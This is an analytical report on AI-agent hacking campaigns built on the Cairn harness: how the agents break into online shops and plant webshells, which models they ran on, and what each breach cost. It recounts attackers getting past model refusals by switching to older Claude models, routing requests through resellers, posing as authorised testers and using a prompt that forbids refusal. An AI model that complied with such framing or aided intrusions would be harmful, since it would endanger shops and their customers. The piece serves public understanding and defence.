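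The agents usually begin an attack on a website by surveying its pages, the software behind them and the company's other internet addresses. They then test the most likely weaknesses one by one, and most tests fail. In Snorre's chart of the project against a major US online retailer, some paths stop short and one reaches the goal, a webshell on the site.

Once the webshell is in place, the agents can move on to another shop, and the hacker can return at any time. The shop keeps taking orders, and its staff may not notice the webshell for weeks because it can be one small file among thousands.

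### The forgotten control panel

In the most detailed example in Satter's story, a big company's main web application withstood the agents' attacks. The agents then searched digital records for other machines connected with the company and found a control panel (the company's, not Cairn's) that was open to the internet. The panel, a page for managing some system, had a subtle weakness in how it processed data. After hours of trial and error, the agents reported that they had used the weakness to make the server run their commands.

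Weaknesses of this general kind arise when a program does more with a visitor's input than its developer intended. For instance, a page may expect a date but pass whatever it receives to another part of the program, which can treat it as a command. It is often easier to notice odd behavior than to find an input that does anything useful, which can take many attempts because the server's responses contain little information about why the last one failed.

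Given how Cairn works, the change of direction probably came from a reason task, in which a worker read the facts on the board, saw that the main application had no obvious hole, and proposed looking for the company's other machines. The operator's short instruction could not have pointed to that particular page.

Fagerland, who has worked in cybersecurity for nearly three decades, told Reuters that this was "not script kiddie stuff". A script kiddie is an unskilled attacker who runs other people's tools without understanding them, and would probably have scanned the main application, found nothing and tried another company. The agents had to pursue the same goal as they changed targets, recognise that a small irregularity mattered, and adjust their attempts for hours. A competent human tester can do this, but it takes skill and most of a working day.

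Unit 42 was less impressed by the agents in its own case, which had mostly exploited familiar flaws such as weak passwords, faulty login checks and old, publicly documented bugs. Its researchers thought that autonomous AI had increased the volume and coverage of attacks but not their complexity. The two views are compatible, because Fagerland was describing one case that had impressed him, out of more than 100 successes, while Unit 42 was describing 25 operations as a whole. Most of the October break-ins may have been just as ordinary.

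Amazon's case is better evidence that the agents can find new flaws. Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026) reports that they found a flaw in an open-source medical imaging program, and that Amazon judged the flaw, with high confidence, to be a zero-day. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, so the agents could not have looked it up in a list of published bugs. They began writing files of their choosing to the server about 11 minutes after first mapping the program's interface.

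A flaw that an agent can find in 11 minutes may not have been well hidden, and perhaps no one had looked for it before. Still, no one has looked for such flaws in a great deal of software, including the custom code behind many shops.

### What the shared board adds to a single model

Cairn's board keeps findings as short entries, so a new worker can read them and start fresh, without everything its predecessors tried. If an operator instead gave the whole job to one model and let it work for a day, the web pages and error messages would overflow its context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once. Early findings would then drop out or shrink into summaries.

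The idea is much older than language models. VIPS's *Blackboard Pattern for Multi-Agent Systems* traces it to Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding project of the 1970s. In the classic pattern, several specialised programs share a workspace, and a controller decides which one acts next. Cairn also has a shared workspace and a dispatcher that assigns tasks, but any worker can take any task.

Cairn's workers also never send each other messages. Its documentation calls this stigmergy, a term from biology for the way ants coordinate through the scent trails they leave. tianpan.co's *The Blackboard Is Back* (2026) argues that without messages, agents don't have to decide who needs to know about a discovery, a decision models make badly under pressure. When agents do send messages, a contradiction between two agents' beliefs may also stay hidden until somebody tries to combine their work. On a shared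 board, every worker can see every finding, so if one finds an old password in a public file, another that is stuck at a login page can try it.

Parallel workers save time when they can work independently, with one examining the login page while another looks for forgotten machines. They help much less when each step depends on the one before. At the big company, for example, no worker could probe the control panel until one of them had found it. This may be part of why a successful break-in took most of a day even with several workers.

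There is some evidence that the design improves results in other fields. *Blackboard Multi-Agent Systems for Information Discovery in Data Science* compares it with several alternatives, including one in which a master agent directs the others. The blackboard version completed 13% to 57% more tasks in relative terms, so a success rate of 20% would have become about 23% to 31%. These were data-science tasks in which the agents first had to find the right data, and the agents had different areas of expertise, unlike Cairn's workers. The result makes it plausible that a shared board also helps with break-ins, but the benefit could be much larger or smaller.

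Cairn's own record comes from an AI penetration testing contest that the Chinese technology company Tencent ran for 610 teams. According to oritera, Cairn's was the only team to solve all 54 problems, though it finished third, presumably because the ranking also counted speed or some other measure. The system had no special hacking tools and had first run in full at four o'clock that morning. The result is impressive, but it doesn't show how much the board helped, because the teams may also have differed in the models they used and in many other ways.

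### Where projects fail

In the October campaign, the same software failed against about nine in ten shops. Unlike a contest problem, which the organisers design to have a solution, a real shop may have no weakness that the agents could find in a day, or none that leads to control of the server.

Many projects fail, and the agents can take a long time to give up on one. Amazon's university case has two examples. In the operation with 148 actions, the agents found a database that anyone could open without a password. They tried several ways to use it to take control of the machine, and all of them failed. Zeljka Zorz reports that they also collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, laboratory websites and research papers. They then spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, again without success.

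The board helps the agents avoid repeating failed attempts, but it doesn't determine when they should give up. A worker that has to propose new intents can nearly always come up with another variation. A human tester might have given up on the database after an hour or two. The agents' persistence adds only token costs for the operator, but it increases the risk of discovery. More than 30,000 login attempts in a little over six hours is about 80 a minute, which ought to set off an alarm on any monitored system.

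Other projects stop before the agents have run out of ideas. According to Radar Digital, NorForge's estimates included interrupted projects as well as failed ones. With more than 1,000 shops on the list, it makes sense to abandon a difficult target and use the tokens elsewhere, but nobody can tell afterwards whether a project that stopped after a day was close to succeeding. The 23-hour average covers only the successes, so if the hacker or the software cut off the longest projects, it is a poor guide to how long breaking into the remaining shops would have taken.

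Cairn can also report success falsely, because a worker decides whether the project has met its goal by reading facts that other workers supplied, and those facts can be wrong. Cairn's documentation defines a fact as a confirmed, objective finding, but the server only keeps the chart consistent and doesn't check whether the entries are true. Their accuracy therefore depends on how well the model interpreted what happened. For example, many websites return an ordinary-looking page when asked for one that doesn't exist, and an agent can mistake that page for a discovery.

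Once such a mistake is on the shared board, every later worker can rely on it. Several agents may spend hours on a login that never worked, or close the project because they believe they already control the server. A worker can also wrongly report that a route is closed. The others then have no reason to try it again, and the shop stays safe only because of the error.

### The author's statement and what Cairn was for

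Cairn is a recent project. SourcePulse's *Cairn by oritera* shows that its page on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, was about a month old in late May 2026. It already had 1,212 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. Unit 42's operators were attacking organisations with it by August, so hackers took about four months to put it to use. (Cisco's security team, Talos, has an unrelated tool called CAIRN, which looks for malware that uses AI.)

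By late November, Amazon had become the fourth security company in about two months to document misuse of Cairn. Its author, le1xia0, had denied in a post on X that it was designed for hacking, calling it "an innovative type of multi-agent architecture."

The documentation partly supports that statement. It restricts Cairn's use to systems that users have explicit permission to test, warns that unauthorised testing may be illegal, and places all responsibility on the user. According to Bot Mutiny, Amazon described Cairn as a research and problem-solving engine built for defenders, a narrower purpose than the one in the documentation but equally legitimate.

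However, Cairn was first shown to work in penetration testing, and its documentation advertises this prominently. One example goal in the documentation is "get a shell", which means gaining the ability to run commands on someone's machine. The operator in Amazon's case used almost the same words. According to Mirko Zorz, Cairn's standard prompts also instruct the model never to refuse a task. A developer of a tool for authorised tests would have a reason to include that instruction, because a model that stops to question every step is of little use. But the instruction works equally well for an intruder, and the software doesn't check whether users have the permission that the documentation demands.

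The statement is therefore believable as a description of le1xia0's intentions. It is much less convincing if it means that nobody could have foreseen break-ins as a side effect. The same would be true of that claim about most penetration-testing tools, and Cairn's author was not the first to publish one with a disclaimer.

It is unclear whether le1xia0 has changed the software since slabb examined it in October. Adding a login would protect the clients of legitimate testers, but it would hide the criminals' panels from researchers like Fagerland. Removing the instruction never to refuse would probably achieve little, because an operator could put it back.

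Any change would also apply only to new copies, because nobody can recall those already in use. Cairn's open-source licence lets people modify the code. The operators Unit 42 described had their own version on a server in Hong Kong, with a set of attack skills that the public project lacks.

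## Which AI models were used

Cairn has no AI model of its own, so whoever runs it has to connect it to one. In the 100-company campaign, the agents appear to have run on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap Chinese model. News reports also mentioned Claude Code, a product of the American company Anthropic, but there is only weak evidence that Anthropic's model, Claude, took part in the attacks.

### DeepSeek and Claude Code in the 100-company campaign

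Satter wrote that the hacker "appeared to be using a mixture" of DeepSeek and Claude Code. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose models share its name. Claude Code is a harness like Cairn or Hermes, a program that runs on the user's computer and lets a model read files, run commands and work through a long task. It normally sends requests to one of Anthropic's Claude models, but a user can set it to use another company's model.

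Many people run other companies' models in Anthropic's Claude Code. The Belgian research institute imec compared Claude Code with two other coding harnesses on 64 programming tasks, and ran all three on Chinese models from the Qwen and GLM families. DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that DeepSeek tested its new model in eight harnesses. On one set of programming tasks, the model scored 69.8 in Claude Code, 72.6 in DeepSeek's own harness and 65.6 in OpenAI's Codex. So anyone choosing software at the time could have read that DeepSeek's model worked well in Claude Code.

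Antipov (2026) gave a more specific account in *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний*, on the day NorForge published. Judging by the names of the worker processes, the hacker used the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Claude Code. Since Claude Code is a program that runs models, this suggests that it was running DeepSeek.

Process names are only moderate evidence of which models ran. The names were probably labels from the hacker's own configuration, and the hacker could have switched models without changing the labels. Some workers may have run on Claude and others on DeepSeek, which is how most people would understand Satter's "mixture".

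Antipov noted that the researchers had no confirmed AI bills, so Fagerland presumably based his $5,000 estimate of the campaign's cost on the price of the model he thought the hacker was using. If so, the estimate can't help identify the model. Otherwise, the low cost would seem to favour DeepSeek, because $5,000 would not pay for much work by a large Claude model on so many sites.

If Claude Code was running DeepSeek, no Claude model received the hacker's instructions or had a chance to refuse them. The campaign would then not be evidence of how well Anthropic's safeguards work, and Anthropic's only role would be having written a popular program. It is more likely that Claude Code was running DeepSeek than a Claude model, but confirming this would require the workers' settings or a provider's account records.

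For the same reason, it is unclear which models were used in a campaign against government systems and other targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. The security company Deepwatch says the campaign's suspected state-sponsored operators used a "split-model" design, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro did the reasoning and Claude Code carried out the commands. But Claude Code is a harness, which carries out commands whichever model is behind it, so this could also describe DeepSeek working inside Claude Code as the only model.

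### The card thief's four models

The evidence is much better for the card-theft campaign, because Gambit had the operator's server and the agents' logs. According to Sela, Cairn ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Strix ran on GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and later on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a larger model than Flash. Hermes, the harness that took the operator's instructions, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

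Cairn therefore probably used the same model in both campaigns. This is only weak evidence that one person ran both, because V4.1 Flash was new, cheap and good at this kind of work, and two unrelated people could easily have picked it.

The models differ widely in price. An April 2026 comparison by Flowtivity listed Opus 4.6 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the predecessor of V4.1 Flash, at $0.14 and $0.28. At those rates, an agent that read ten million tokens and wrote 200,000 would cost $55 with Opus and about $1.50 with Flash. V4 Pro cost $1.74 and $3.48, but heeki reports in *the token bill arrives* that DeepSeek later made a 75% price cut permanent, which would lower those prices to about $0.44 and $0.87.

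The cheapest model makes sense for Cairn, whose workers read web pages and error messages for hours and mostly fail. Hermes had to interpret a few vague words from the operator and decide how to act on them, so a better model was probably worth the money.

The cheap model also performed well. Noqta's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) describes a 31 July update that raised V4 Flash's score on CyberGym, a test of handling real software flaws, from 38.7 to 76.7. The whole gain came from further training, and DeepSeek left the design and price unchanged. Gartner's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash Sets New Cost-Efficiency Standard* rated the model close to the best available at using tools, coding and running commands, for about a tenth of the cost. The list prices suggest a larger saving, perhaps because a cheaper model needs more attempts. Judging by its version number, V4.1 Flash came out after this update,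 so it was at most about six weeks old when the card thief used it in mid-September.

The operators in the espionage case that Unit 42 studied also switched between models. Mirko Zorz reports that they ran 13 of their 25 operations on GLM 5.2, eight on DeepSeek V4 Flash and four on V4 Pro. They seem to have compared the models as they went and used V4 Pro to retry targets where V4 Flash had failed.

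### Why the card thief chose an older Claude model

Opus 4.6 was used even though Anthropic had already released Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.0. Sela says this was because the newer models had refused Hermes's requests.

AI companies train their models to refuse requests that look criminal, and some also run separate filters that check what users send. These defences tend to improve with each new model. But companies usually keep selling older models for a while because customers have built products around them, so a user can go back to an older model if the new one refuses a request. The operator also tried to weaken the safeguards.

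The refusals left the thief with a less capable model but did not stop the campaign. The operator evidently found the older model's answers useful enough to keep paying for them.

The operator might not have needed Claude. Unit 42 found that a Chinese-speaking operator in a different campaign ran Hermes on DeepSeek and had also set up several other models, including Qwen. That operator's agents picked targets, looked for attack tools and launched attacks on their own, although the operator did some of the successful break-ins by hand.

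Other attackers have also used Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) relays findings by the security company CrowdStrike, first reported in WIRED, on attacks between May and August. One group worked in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Indonesian and one in Russian. They mostly used versions of Claude, and all of them got around the models' safeguards, often by presenting the work as authorised security testing. The group working in Spanish and English targeted health care in Argentina and compromised at least 15 organisations.

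That excuse is hard to deal with because it is often true and the model can't check with the website's owner. If the model refuses everyone who makes it, legitimate testers lose a useful tool and criminals may try another model.

Defenders have already had trouble getting help from closed models. A letter in The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* says Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flagged a request to scan a program called OpenWorker for security problems. The letter compares this with what happened at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. After OpenAI accidentally attacked it, Hugging Face couldn't get closed models to help with its defence, so it turned to GLM 5.2. Strix was using the same model to look for security flaws in online shops.

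### What providers could see and block

The card thief bought access to models through OpenRouter, a service that sells many companies' models through a single account. A customer pays one bill and can switch models by changing a name in the settings, which makes it easy to try another model when one refuses a request.

Using a reseller also splits up the information that might expose a criminal. A company that sells its model directly sees the requests, the payment details and the pattern of use over weeks, and can close the account. When a request comes through a reseller, the model can still refuse it, but the developer may not know which customer sent it, which makes it harder to link suspicious requests or ban the person behind them. The reseller knows the customer but may keep little of what the customer wrote, for privacy reasons. OpenRouter could have closed the card thief's account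 if it had known what the account was for. Heavy spending would have been weak evidence, because many software companies spend more.

Closing accounts also has limits. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that AI developers used fake accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where a request comes from, to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. A hacker who had lost an account could use the same methods to get another.

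Developers have the least control over models with open weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the files and suitable computers can run it. DeepSeek published the weights of V4 Flash, and Flowtivity lists V4 Pro as open too. DeepSeek can monitor requests to its own servers, but not requests to a copy that someone else is running.

Most hackers probably don't run their own copies. V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), far too many for an ordinary computer to handle at a useful speed. It is easier to pay a company that already has the machines, at 14 cents per million tokens, but that company can see the requests and refuse to serve the customer. The card thief used such a company, and the hacker in the October campaign probably did too, though it is unclear which one. Open weights would have helped them mainly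 if the company had caught and banned them, because they could then have bought access to the same model from another company or, with enough money, rented machines to run it themselves.

If Claude Code sends its requests to DeepSeek, Anthropic's filters do not inspect them, and banning the user from Claude would not affect the attack.

Satter's story quotes several victims and Cairn's author but no AI company. The coverage of the card thefts does not seem to include a response from Anthropic, DeepSeek or OpenRouter either, so it is unclear whether any of them noticed the activity or closed an account.

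### No established role for Moonshot's Kimi

The main reports name models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Anthropic. They do not establish that either operator used Kimi, the family of models from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot may have become associated with the attacks because of an announcement it made about a new model on 24 October, five days after the Reuters story.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about hacking and computer security from its training data and practice tasks, while keeping general programming. The company planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November and said it did not want them to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

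This approach suits an open model because it reduces the model's knowledge instead of adding a filter that a user could switch off. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the changes. It failed about twice as often as that version but still did better than the previous Kimi model. Someone with the weights could train the missing skills back in, though this would take data, money and expertise.

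Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported in July that the previous generation, Kimi K3, had scored 32.2% in a test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. That was a different test, so the score is little help in judging how much Kimi had improved by October.

AsiaOne reports that in mid-October the Chinese government proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools that search for vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for comment. It could greatly affect models like DeepSeek's if it covered general-purpose weights that anyone abroad can download, but it may not cover a model that writes ordinary programs and can also find vulnerabilities.

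### Whether restricting the strongest models would have prevented the attacks

The agents that broke into shops in the card-theft campaign ran on a budget model, and those in the October campaign seem to have done so too. The only Claude model known to have been used in either campaign was an old one, which the card thief used because the newer ones had refused. In the Unit 42 case that Mirko Zorz described, neither GLM nor DeepSeek refused, and the operators got into systems or took data at 10 organisations without using any American model.

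State-backed hackers also seem to find DeepSeek good enough. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported in August that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI and using it to write advanced malware.

It is easier to defend the more modest claim that restrictions on the strongest models kept the damage down. The October hacker failed to break into most of the targets. A stronger model would presumably have broken into some of those, and the gap between Kimi and the American models in the July test suggests that the difference could be large. But most of the break-ins may have depended on familiar flaws that a budget model can already find. If so, a stronger model would mainly have added break-ins at harder targets.

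The benefit also shrinks as cheap models catch up. V4 Flash nearly doubled its CyberGym score in a single update, so an ability that only the best models have in spring may be available for a few cents per million tokens by autumn. Restricting the best models could slow this if cheaper ones improve partly by learning from their answers. But Anthropic's complaint about distillation suggests that developers can get those answers even when the company tries to stop them.

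Restrictions on the budget models would have affected these two campaigns more directly. DeepSeek could have trained V4.1 Flash the way Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro, and the companies that host it could have looked for customers whose agents were attacking one shop after another. Either measure would probably have protected some of the shops. Both would also have hindered people testing their own sites, including small businesses that can't afford a professional tester and may have only a cheap model to help them.

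## What each break-in cost

Cheap models kept the AI bills low in both campaigns. The best-known figures are $50 per successful breach for the October attacks and $25 per company targeted, successfully or not, for the earlier card thefts. These figures aren't directly comparable, so the card thief was probably not twice as efficient.

### Where the $50 comes from

Satter reported a cost of $50 per break-in, which is the estimated AI bill of $5,000 divided by the roughly 100 companies breached. The agents tried 1,200 sites, so the bill comes to $4.17 per site, the figure Sanabria (2026) gave in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* the day after the story appeared. About one attempt in twelve succeeded, so the $50 includes the cost of about eleven failed attempts.

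NorForge seems to have started from the cost of a single project. According to Radar Digital, NorForge estimated that projects cost about $5 on average, including those that failed or stopped early, and that about 10% succeeded. Dividing $5 by 10% also gives $50 per successful project. The $5,000 total then looks like the cost per project multiplied by the number of projects and rounded, since 1,100 projects at $5 each would cost $5,500.

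Rounding makes little difference. NorForge's figure of $5 with an 8% success rate gives about $60 per breach, and $4.17 with a 10% success rate gives $42. If a quarter of the reported breaches never happened, the same $5,000 comes to $67 per real breach.

The $5 figure is much less certain. NorForge acknowledged considerable uncertainty because it had no access to the agents' token use, so it had to estimate how much text they had read and written and infer the model from the workers' names. Besides the name that combined Claude Code with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Fadda lists one that pointed to a DeepSeek model bought through OpenRouter.

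A wrong guess about the model could change the estimate a lot. Reading about 35 million tokens costs $5 at the list price of V4.1 Flash's predecessor, but would have cost nearly $180 with Claude Opus 4.6. If Fagerland priced all the work at the DeepSeek rate but a tenth of it went through Opus, the average project would have cost about $22 and each breach about $220.

### The card thief's bill

Gambit had better evidence because it found a record of the card thief's spending. Sela reports that the thief's OpenRouter account showed $7,005.71 spent over four weeks, as of 25 August. The thief then continued for three more weeks, with about twice as many model calls per day. Sela put the full cost at $12,000 to $18,000.

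The first four weeks cost $250 a day. If each later call cost the same, twice as many calls would cost $500 a day, bringing the total to about $17,500. The total would be at the lower end of the range if each later call cost about half as much, which is plausible because the September attacks relied on Cairn and the inexpensive V4.1 Flash.

The $25 figure comes from a separate cost review that the operator had made. It covered 101 completed scans, most likely Strix scans, which cost an average of $25.46 and ranged from $3.13 to $79.31 per target. Together they cost about $2,570, or between 14% and 21% of Sela's estimated total. The operator therefore spent a good deal on things other than completed scans, so $25 understates the full cost of attacking a company.

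A fair comparison should use the same unit for both campaigns. The October hacker spent $4 to $5 per target, while the card thief spent $25 per target on the scan alone. The October hacker spent about $50 per breach. The card thief's cost per breach has to be calculated from the six days in September for which Gambit counted both projects and victims.

If spending was spread evenly over the last three weeks, those six days cost between $1,400 and $3,100. The agents compromised at least 27 companies in that time, so each break-in cost roughly $50 to $120. This estimate leaves out scans that the operator had paid for in August, and some of the 27 companies were only partly compromised. The card thief probably paid at least as much per breach as the October hacker, despite the lower number in the headline.

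The same six days give a rough check on NorForge's $5 estimate. The card thief launched 105 Cairn projects in that time, so the bill comes to $14 to $30 per project. That is an upper limit for Cairn, because the bill also covered Hermes, which ran on the far more expensive Opus. NorForge's estimate could still be right, but it looks low. Even at $30 per project, the October campaign would have cost $36,000, or about $360 per breach.

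Sanabria, who advises companies on likely attacks, calls the October method inefficient and relatively expensive. A hacker who knew what to look for would not pay an agent to investigate every shop from scratch. This seems right, because an ordinary scanning program can find many common security holes for almost nothing, and the agents could then work only on the shops that looked promising.

He also suggests that running models on the hacker's own computer would have been cheaper, but this is less convincing. A machine big enough to run V4.1 Flash would probably have cost more than the entire $5,000, and a smaller model would probably have broken into fewer shops.

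### Costs outside the AI bill

Hosting probably cost little. If each of the fourteen panels Snorre found had its own rented server at $50 a month, an assumed but fairly generous price, the total would be $700, or $7 per breach.

The list of targets may also have cost something, since it included traffic figures of a kind that some companies sell. It is unclear whether the hacker bought the list, compiled it from free sources or got it from another criminal.

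The operator's time is easier to estimate for the card thief, who typed 1,951 prompts. If each prompt took three minutes, including reading the agent's last report, the total would be about 98 hours. At an assumed $30 an hour, that time would add about $2,900, roughly a fifth of the AI bill. Setting up the harnesses and writing the attack instructions would take more time, but the operator could reuse them.

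Making money from a breach may cost more than all the earlier steps. A webshell earns nothing by itself, so someone has to install a skimmer, wait for customers to enter their cards, and then use the cards or sell them before the banks block them. The hacker could instead sell the access to another criminal, presumably for much less than the cards would bring in.

AIA0001 seemed to be leaving this step for later, so the October campaign may not have earned anything by the time NorForge published. In *AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports*, Cross (2026) calls such a campaign profitable "by a margin the attacker's cost sheet makes clear", but costs can't establish a profit without some record of income.

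The card thief took 600,000 records, which puts the AI bill at two or three cents per card. All of the records came from two companies, though, and the thief had to pay for hundreds of other attempts to find those two.

### When an attack pays

Let c be the cost of one attempt, p the chance that it succeeds, and V the average value of a breach to the attacker. An attempt earns p × V on average, so it is profitable when p × V is greater than c, which means a breach must be worth more than c/p.

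For the October campaign, c is $4.17 and p is one in twelve, so the break-even value is $50. This matches the original figure because the number of attempts cancels out. The formula is more useful for calculating how the break-even value changes with the cost or the success rate. The table gives the break-even value of a breach for three costs: the October average, the card thief's average scan and the card thief's most expensive scan.

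| Cost per attempt | 1% succeed | 8.3% succeed | 25% succeed | 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.17 | $417 | $50 | $17 | $8 |
| $25.46 | $2,546 | $306 | $102 | $51 |
| $79.31 | $7,931 | $952 | $317 | $159 |

The two right-hand columns are plausible. The card thief's 105 projects produced 27 compromises, a rate of about 26%. In the espionage campaign that Zorz described, the rate was at most 53% (10 of at least 19 organisations). Those operators had picked their targets individually and sometimes started with working passwords, so a criminal with a list of a thousand unfamiliar shops would probably succeed less often.

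A high success rate can make up for a high cost per target. An attacker who spends $25 per target and succeeds half the time breaks even if each breach is worth $50, while one who spends $4 and succeeds one time in twelve breaks even at $48. Careful research and indiscriminate attacks can therefore be about equally economical. If the attacker has enough targets, indiscriminate attacks do far more harm for the same money, because many more shops face an intruder or at least a day of probing.

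Costs outside the AI bill also raise the break-even value of a breach. If one attempt in twelve succeeds, an extra dollar per attempt adds $12, because the attacker pays it for the failures too. A cost that arises only after a breach, such as the cost of making money from the breached shop, is added once. If that cost is m, the breach has to be worth more than c/p + m, where c is the cost per attempt and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

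Suppose the hacker spends four hours on each breached shop, installing a skimmer and selling the cards. At $30 an hour, m is $120, which raises the break-even value from $50 to $170 and makes human work most of the cost. Cheaper tokens could save this attacker at most $50 per breach, while an agent that took over the four hours of work would save up to $120. The card thief had already automated some of this work, since Hermes could install the skimmers.

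V is an average over all breaches, including the worthless ones. SharkNinja's product-support site, for example, is probably worth very little to a card thief, while the value of the card thefts was concentrated in two companies. Two very good breaches can make up for 98 poor ones, but an attacker with only ten breaches may well have no good ones. Low costs also help because they let an attacker make enough attempts that a lucky result is likely.

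### Comparison with human work

A professional penetration test of a website is an obvious benchmark. Prices vary a great deal, but a specialist who worked for three days at an assumed $1,000 a day would charge $3,000. The comparable AI figure is the $4.17 per attempt, not the $50 per breach, because a client pays for the test whether or not the tester gets in. The human test therefore costs about 700 times as much as an AI attempt.

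But a tester does more than an intruder, who can stop at the first security flaw that leads to the server. The tester tries to find all the serious flaws, explains how to fix them, and takes care not to damage a working shop. The tester's fee also covers insurance, contracts and a legitimate salary, which a criminal doesn't pay. A good tester would probably break into more than one shop in twelve, which would make the gap in cost per successful break-in smaller than 700 to one.

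A criminal's more relevant alternative is to do the work by hand. At $30 an hour, spending an eight-hour day on each shop costs $240. At the October agents' success rate, each breach would have to be worth $2,880 to break even, compared with $50 for the agents. A skilled hacker would abandon many shops within an hour, and at one hour per shop the break-even value falls to $360. That is still about seven times the agents' figure, and a person could not have tried 1,200 shops in three weeks.

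### Whether small shops are now worth attacking

Cross says NorForge claims that such attacks make smaller online shops financially viable targets for the first time, but doesn't quote the company. The break-even test supports the first part of the claim, that smaller shops are viable targets. If a thief makes $1 from each stolen card after all other expenses, a $50 breach pays for itself after 50 orders, or less than a month at a shop with two orders a day. At $360 per breach, the figure implied by the highest estimate of the October costs, breaking even would take six months at the same shop, and its staff might find the skimmer first.

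Small shops may also be easier to break into. Sanabria writes that Cairn mostly found flaws that are easy to prevent, such as upload forms that accept malicious files and parts of a site that don't check who is making a request. A shop with no security staff is presumably more likely to have these flaws, so the success rate could be higher than the October average and the break-even value could be lower.

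AIA0001 chose not to attack the smallest shops, apparently setting a lower limit of 200,000 visits a month. If one visit in fifty leads to an order, a shop that size takes 4,000 orders a month. At $1 per card, a skimmer there would earn $4,000 in the first month, 80 times the $50 needed to break even. A shop with only 2,500 visits a month would also have covered the AI bill.

The hacker probably passed over small shops because busy ones were a better use of time. Each attempt occupied the agents for up to a day or more, and each breach would later need some human attention. As long as there are enough busy shops to attack, a small shop can be safe even if it is worth more than it costs to attack.

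Sanabria gives an older example. In 2016, the two criminals who broke into the ride-hailing company Uber had a script that found more than 100,000 working logins to companies' private code. They ranked the companies by the popularity of their websites and started at the top, but they had time to use only one other set of logins before their arrest. Nearly all the other companies escaped because two people could not exploit so many logins. Sanabria argues that an ordinary company's main protection used to be the shortage of criminals relative to targets.

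Agents weaken that protection by letting each criminal try far more sites, though less so if someone still has to turn every breach into money by hand, as the Uber case suggests. The smallest shops would be in much more danger if agents could also manage the skimmers and sell the cards, or if many more criminals began competing for the busy shops.

Criminals have attacked small shops in bulk for years, usually by writing one script for a known flaw in a popular e-commerce package and running it against every shop that hadn't installed the fix. Those attacks cost almost nothing per shop, even compared with the break-ins reported in October. Agents mainly increase the risk to shops with custom software or an unusual setup, because attackers used to have to study each of those sites separately.

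Cross also argues that defenders can no longer deter attackers by making failed attempts more expensive, but the formula suggests that they still have some influence. If enough shops fixed their simplest flaws to cut the success rate from 8.3% to 1%, the break-even value would rise from $50 to $417 at the same token price. One shop can't do that alone, but if it closes the hole the agents would have used, it avoids the breach whatever the other shops do.

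## The companies affected and the data at risk

Reuters named three of the more than 100 companies: Deere, the appliance maker SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. All three are large American manufacturers, although the campaign targeted online shops. Reuters presumably chose names that readers would recognise, so they are a poor guide to the typical victim.

### What the companies said

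Deere told Satter that it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed." It did not say which site the agents had entered or for how long. A company can search its logs honestly and still miss a theft, because web servers normally log every page request but many keep no record of what a program on the server reads from a database. The word "sensitive" also may not cover names, email addresses or past orders. Still, the statement is consistent with NorForge's view that the hacker wanted access to use later.

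SharkNinja said the hack had hit a standalone site that held only product support information, and that the company had contained the threat.

Cummins confirmed the least. It said it was "investigating the report of a potential cyber-attack" on a website that an outside vendor runs for it. Although Cummins did not confirm a break-in, Satter's opening sentence lists it among the companies whose sites the hacker broke into, presumably based on the Cairn records alone. Radar Digital called all three companies "potentially affected", which is about right for Cummins but too cautious for the other two.

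Two smaller businesses, which Satter did not name, also acknowledged a compromise. The other victims in the Cairn data did not return messages, so only about one victim in twenty has said anything. Lawyers often advise companies to stay silent until an investigation is over.

The companies that answered are probably better able to deal with the break-ins than the rest, because a business that can reply to a reporter usually has someone who can look for the webshell and remove it. Some of the companies that didn't answer may have no one to do this, and their webshells could still be in place.

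### Targets by country and sector

AIA0001 targeted what Snorre called "a wide swath of organizations", mostly in the United States, Japan and Australia. No Japanese, Australian or Canadian victim seems to have publicly identified itself.

Online shops probably make up most of the list, given the hacker's instructions, but companies in other industries also sell online. The hacker filtered for sites with traffic and a working checkout, so a manufacturer that sells spare parts online would pass as easily as a fashion retailer. This may be how companies like Deere ended up on the list. Antipov reports that NorForge found a large parts supplier's site with a working webshell, which an outsider could use to upload files to the server.

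Snorre's description covers everyone the agents attacked, and the mix of companies they actually broke into could be different. Only about one attempt in twelve succeeded, so if shops in one country tended to run older software, that country could have a small share of the attempts but a large share of the breaches. A breakdown of the successful break-ins would be more useful, but NorForge may have had good reason not to publish one, because a category with few companies could reveal who they were.

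### From an attempt to stolen data

Headlines about the campaign often don't distinguish between attempts, breaches, persistent access and stolen data. Arghire's headline says hackers broke into over 100 organisations, while the summary of the same article says they "hit hundreds". Both can be true if "hit" includes failed attempts, but many readers will take it to mean hundreds of break-ins.

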